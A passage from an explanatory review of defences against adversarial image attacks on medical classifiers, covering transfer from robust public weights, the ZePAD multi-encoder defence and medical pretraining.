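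Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared transfer across 36 models in *Defense That Attacks* and found that adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained models transferred better than those computed on standard ones. Publishing robust weights may therefore give attackers a better surrogate. This does not mean that robust targets are easier to fool. Researchers could test whether they are by fine-tuning a surrogate and a target from the same robust weights on medical images, then comparing transfer between them with transfer between two ordinary pretrained networks.

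*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training restored a vision transformer's accuracy on attacked skin images. But that experiment trained the classifiers adversarially on the skin images, so it doesn't show whether robust ImageNet weights would be enough.

### Combining several encoders

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes a defence called ZePAD for developers who build on public backbones, or encoders. It combines two public encoders, which the developer trains further on adversarial examples, with a third that the developer trains only on their own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the more confident classifiers count for more in the final answer:

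$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

Here $m_i$ is the highest probability that classifier $i$ gives to any class, and $W_i$ is the classifier's weight in the decision. A classifier with $m_i = 0.9$ gets about six times the weight of one with $m_i = 0.5$. The third encoder's classifier is expected to be more confident on clean images, and the other two on adversarial ones.

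The researchers tested ZePAD against an attacker who knew the pretraining method and dataset of the developer's public encoder and used perturbations of up to 10 grey levels. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.1% to 87.0% on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy on clean images mostly held steady or improved, but with one encoder it fell by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10.

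The gain in clean accuracy seems to come from the third encoder. In a test on animal photographs, removing it lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the 85.0% of the undefended model. A hospital with few images may be unable to train a useful encoder of its own, and so could miss this gain. None of the six datasets was medical. An attacker who knew about ZePAD could try to fool both public encoders at once, and a convincing test would have to include that attack.

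### Pretraining on medical images

A developer could also pretrain on medical images instead of ImageNet. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared ImageNet weights with weights from RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images, on chest X-rays and CT scans. The two gave similar accuracy, but networks pretrained on ImageNet relied much more on confounders, features that go along with a disease in the training images without being signs of it. This is a good reason to consider medical weights, but a network that relies less on confounders may still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. RadImageNet weights are also public, so an attacker could start from them.

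Private weights would avoid that problem. Minagi and colleagues suggest pretraining on many unlabelled medical images, then fine-tuning on a smaller labelled set, but they did not test this. A hospital with a large archive could do this and keep the weights private.

The results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest the most that private pretraining might gain. Their pretrained retinal networks kept most of their AUC when attacked from randomly initialized surrogates. If private pretraining gave the same clean AUC and attackers' surrogates resembled the target no more closely than these did, it would beat random initialization on both clean and attacked images. But a medically pretrained network may have more in common with an ImageNet surrogate than with a randomly initialized one, so the real protection could be smaller.
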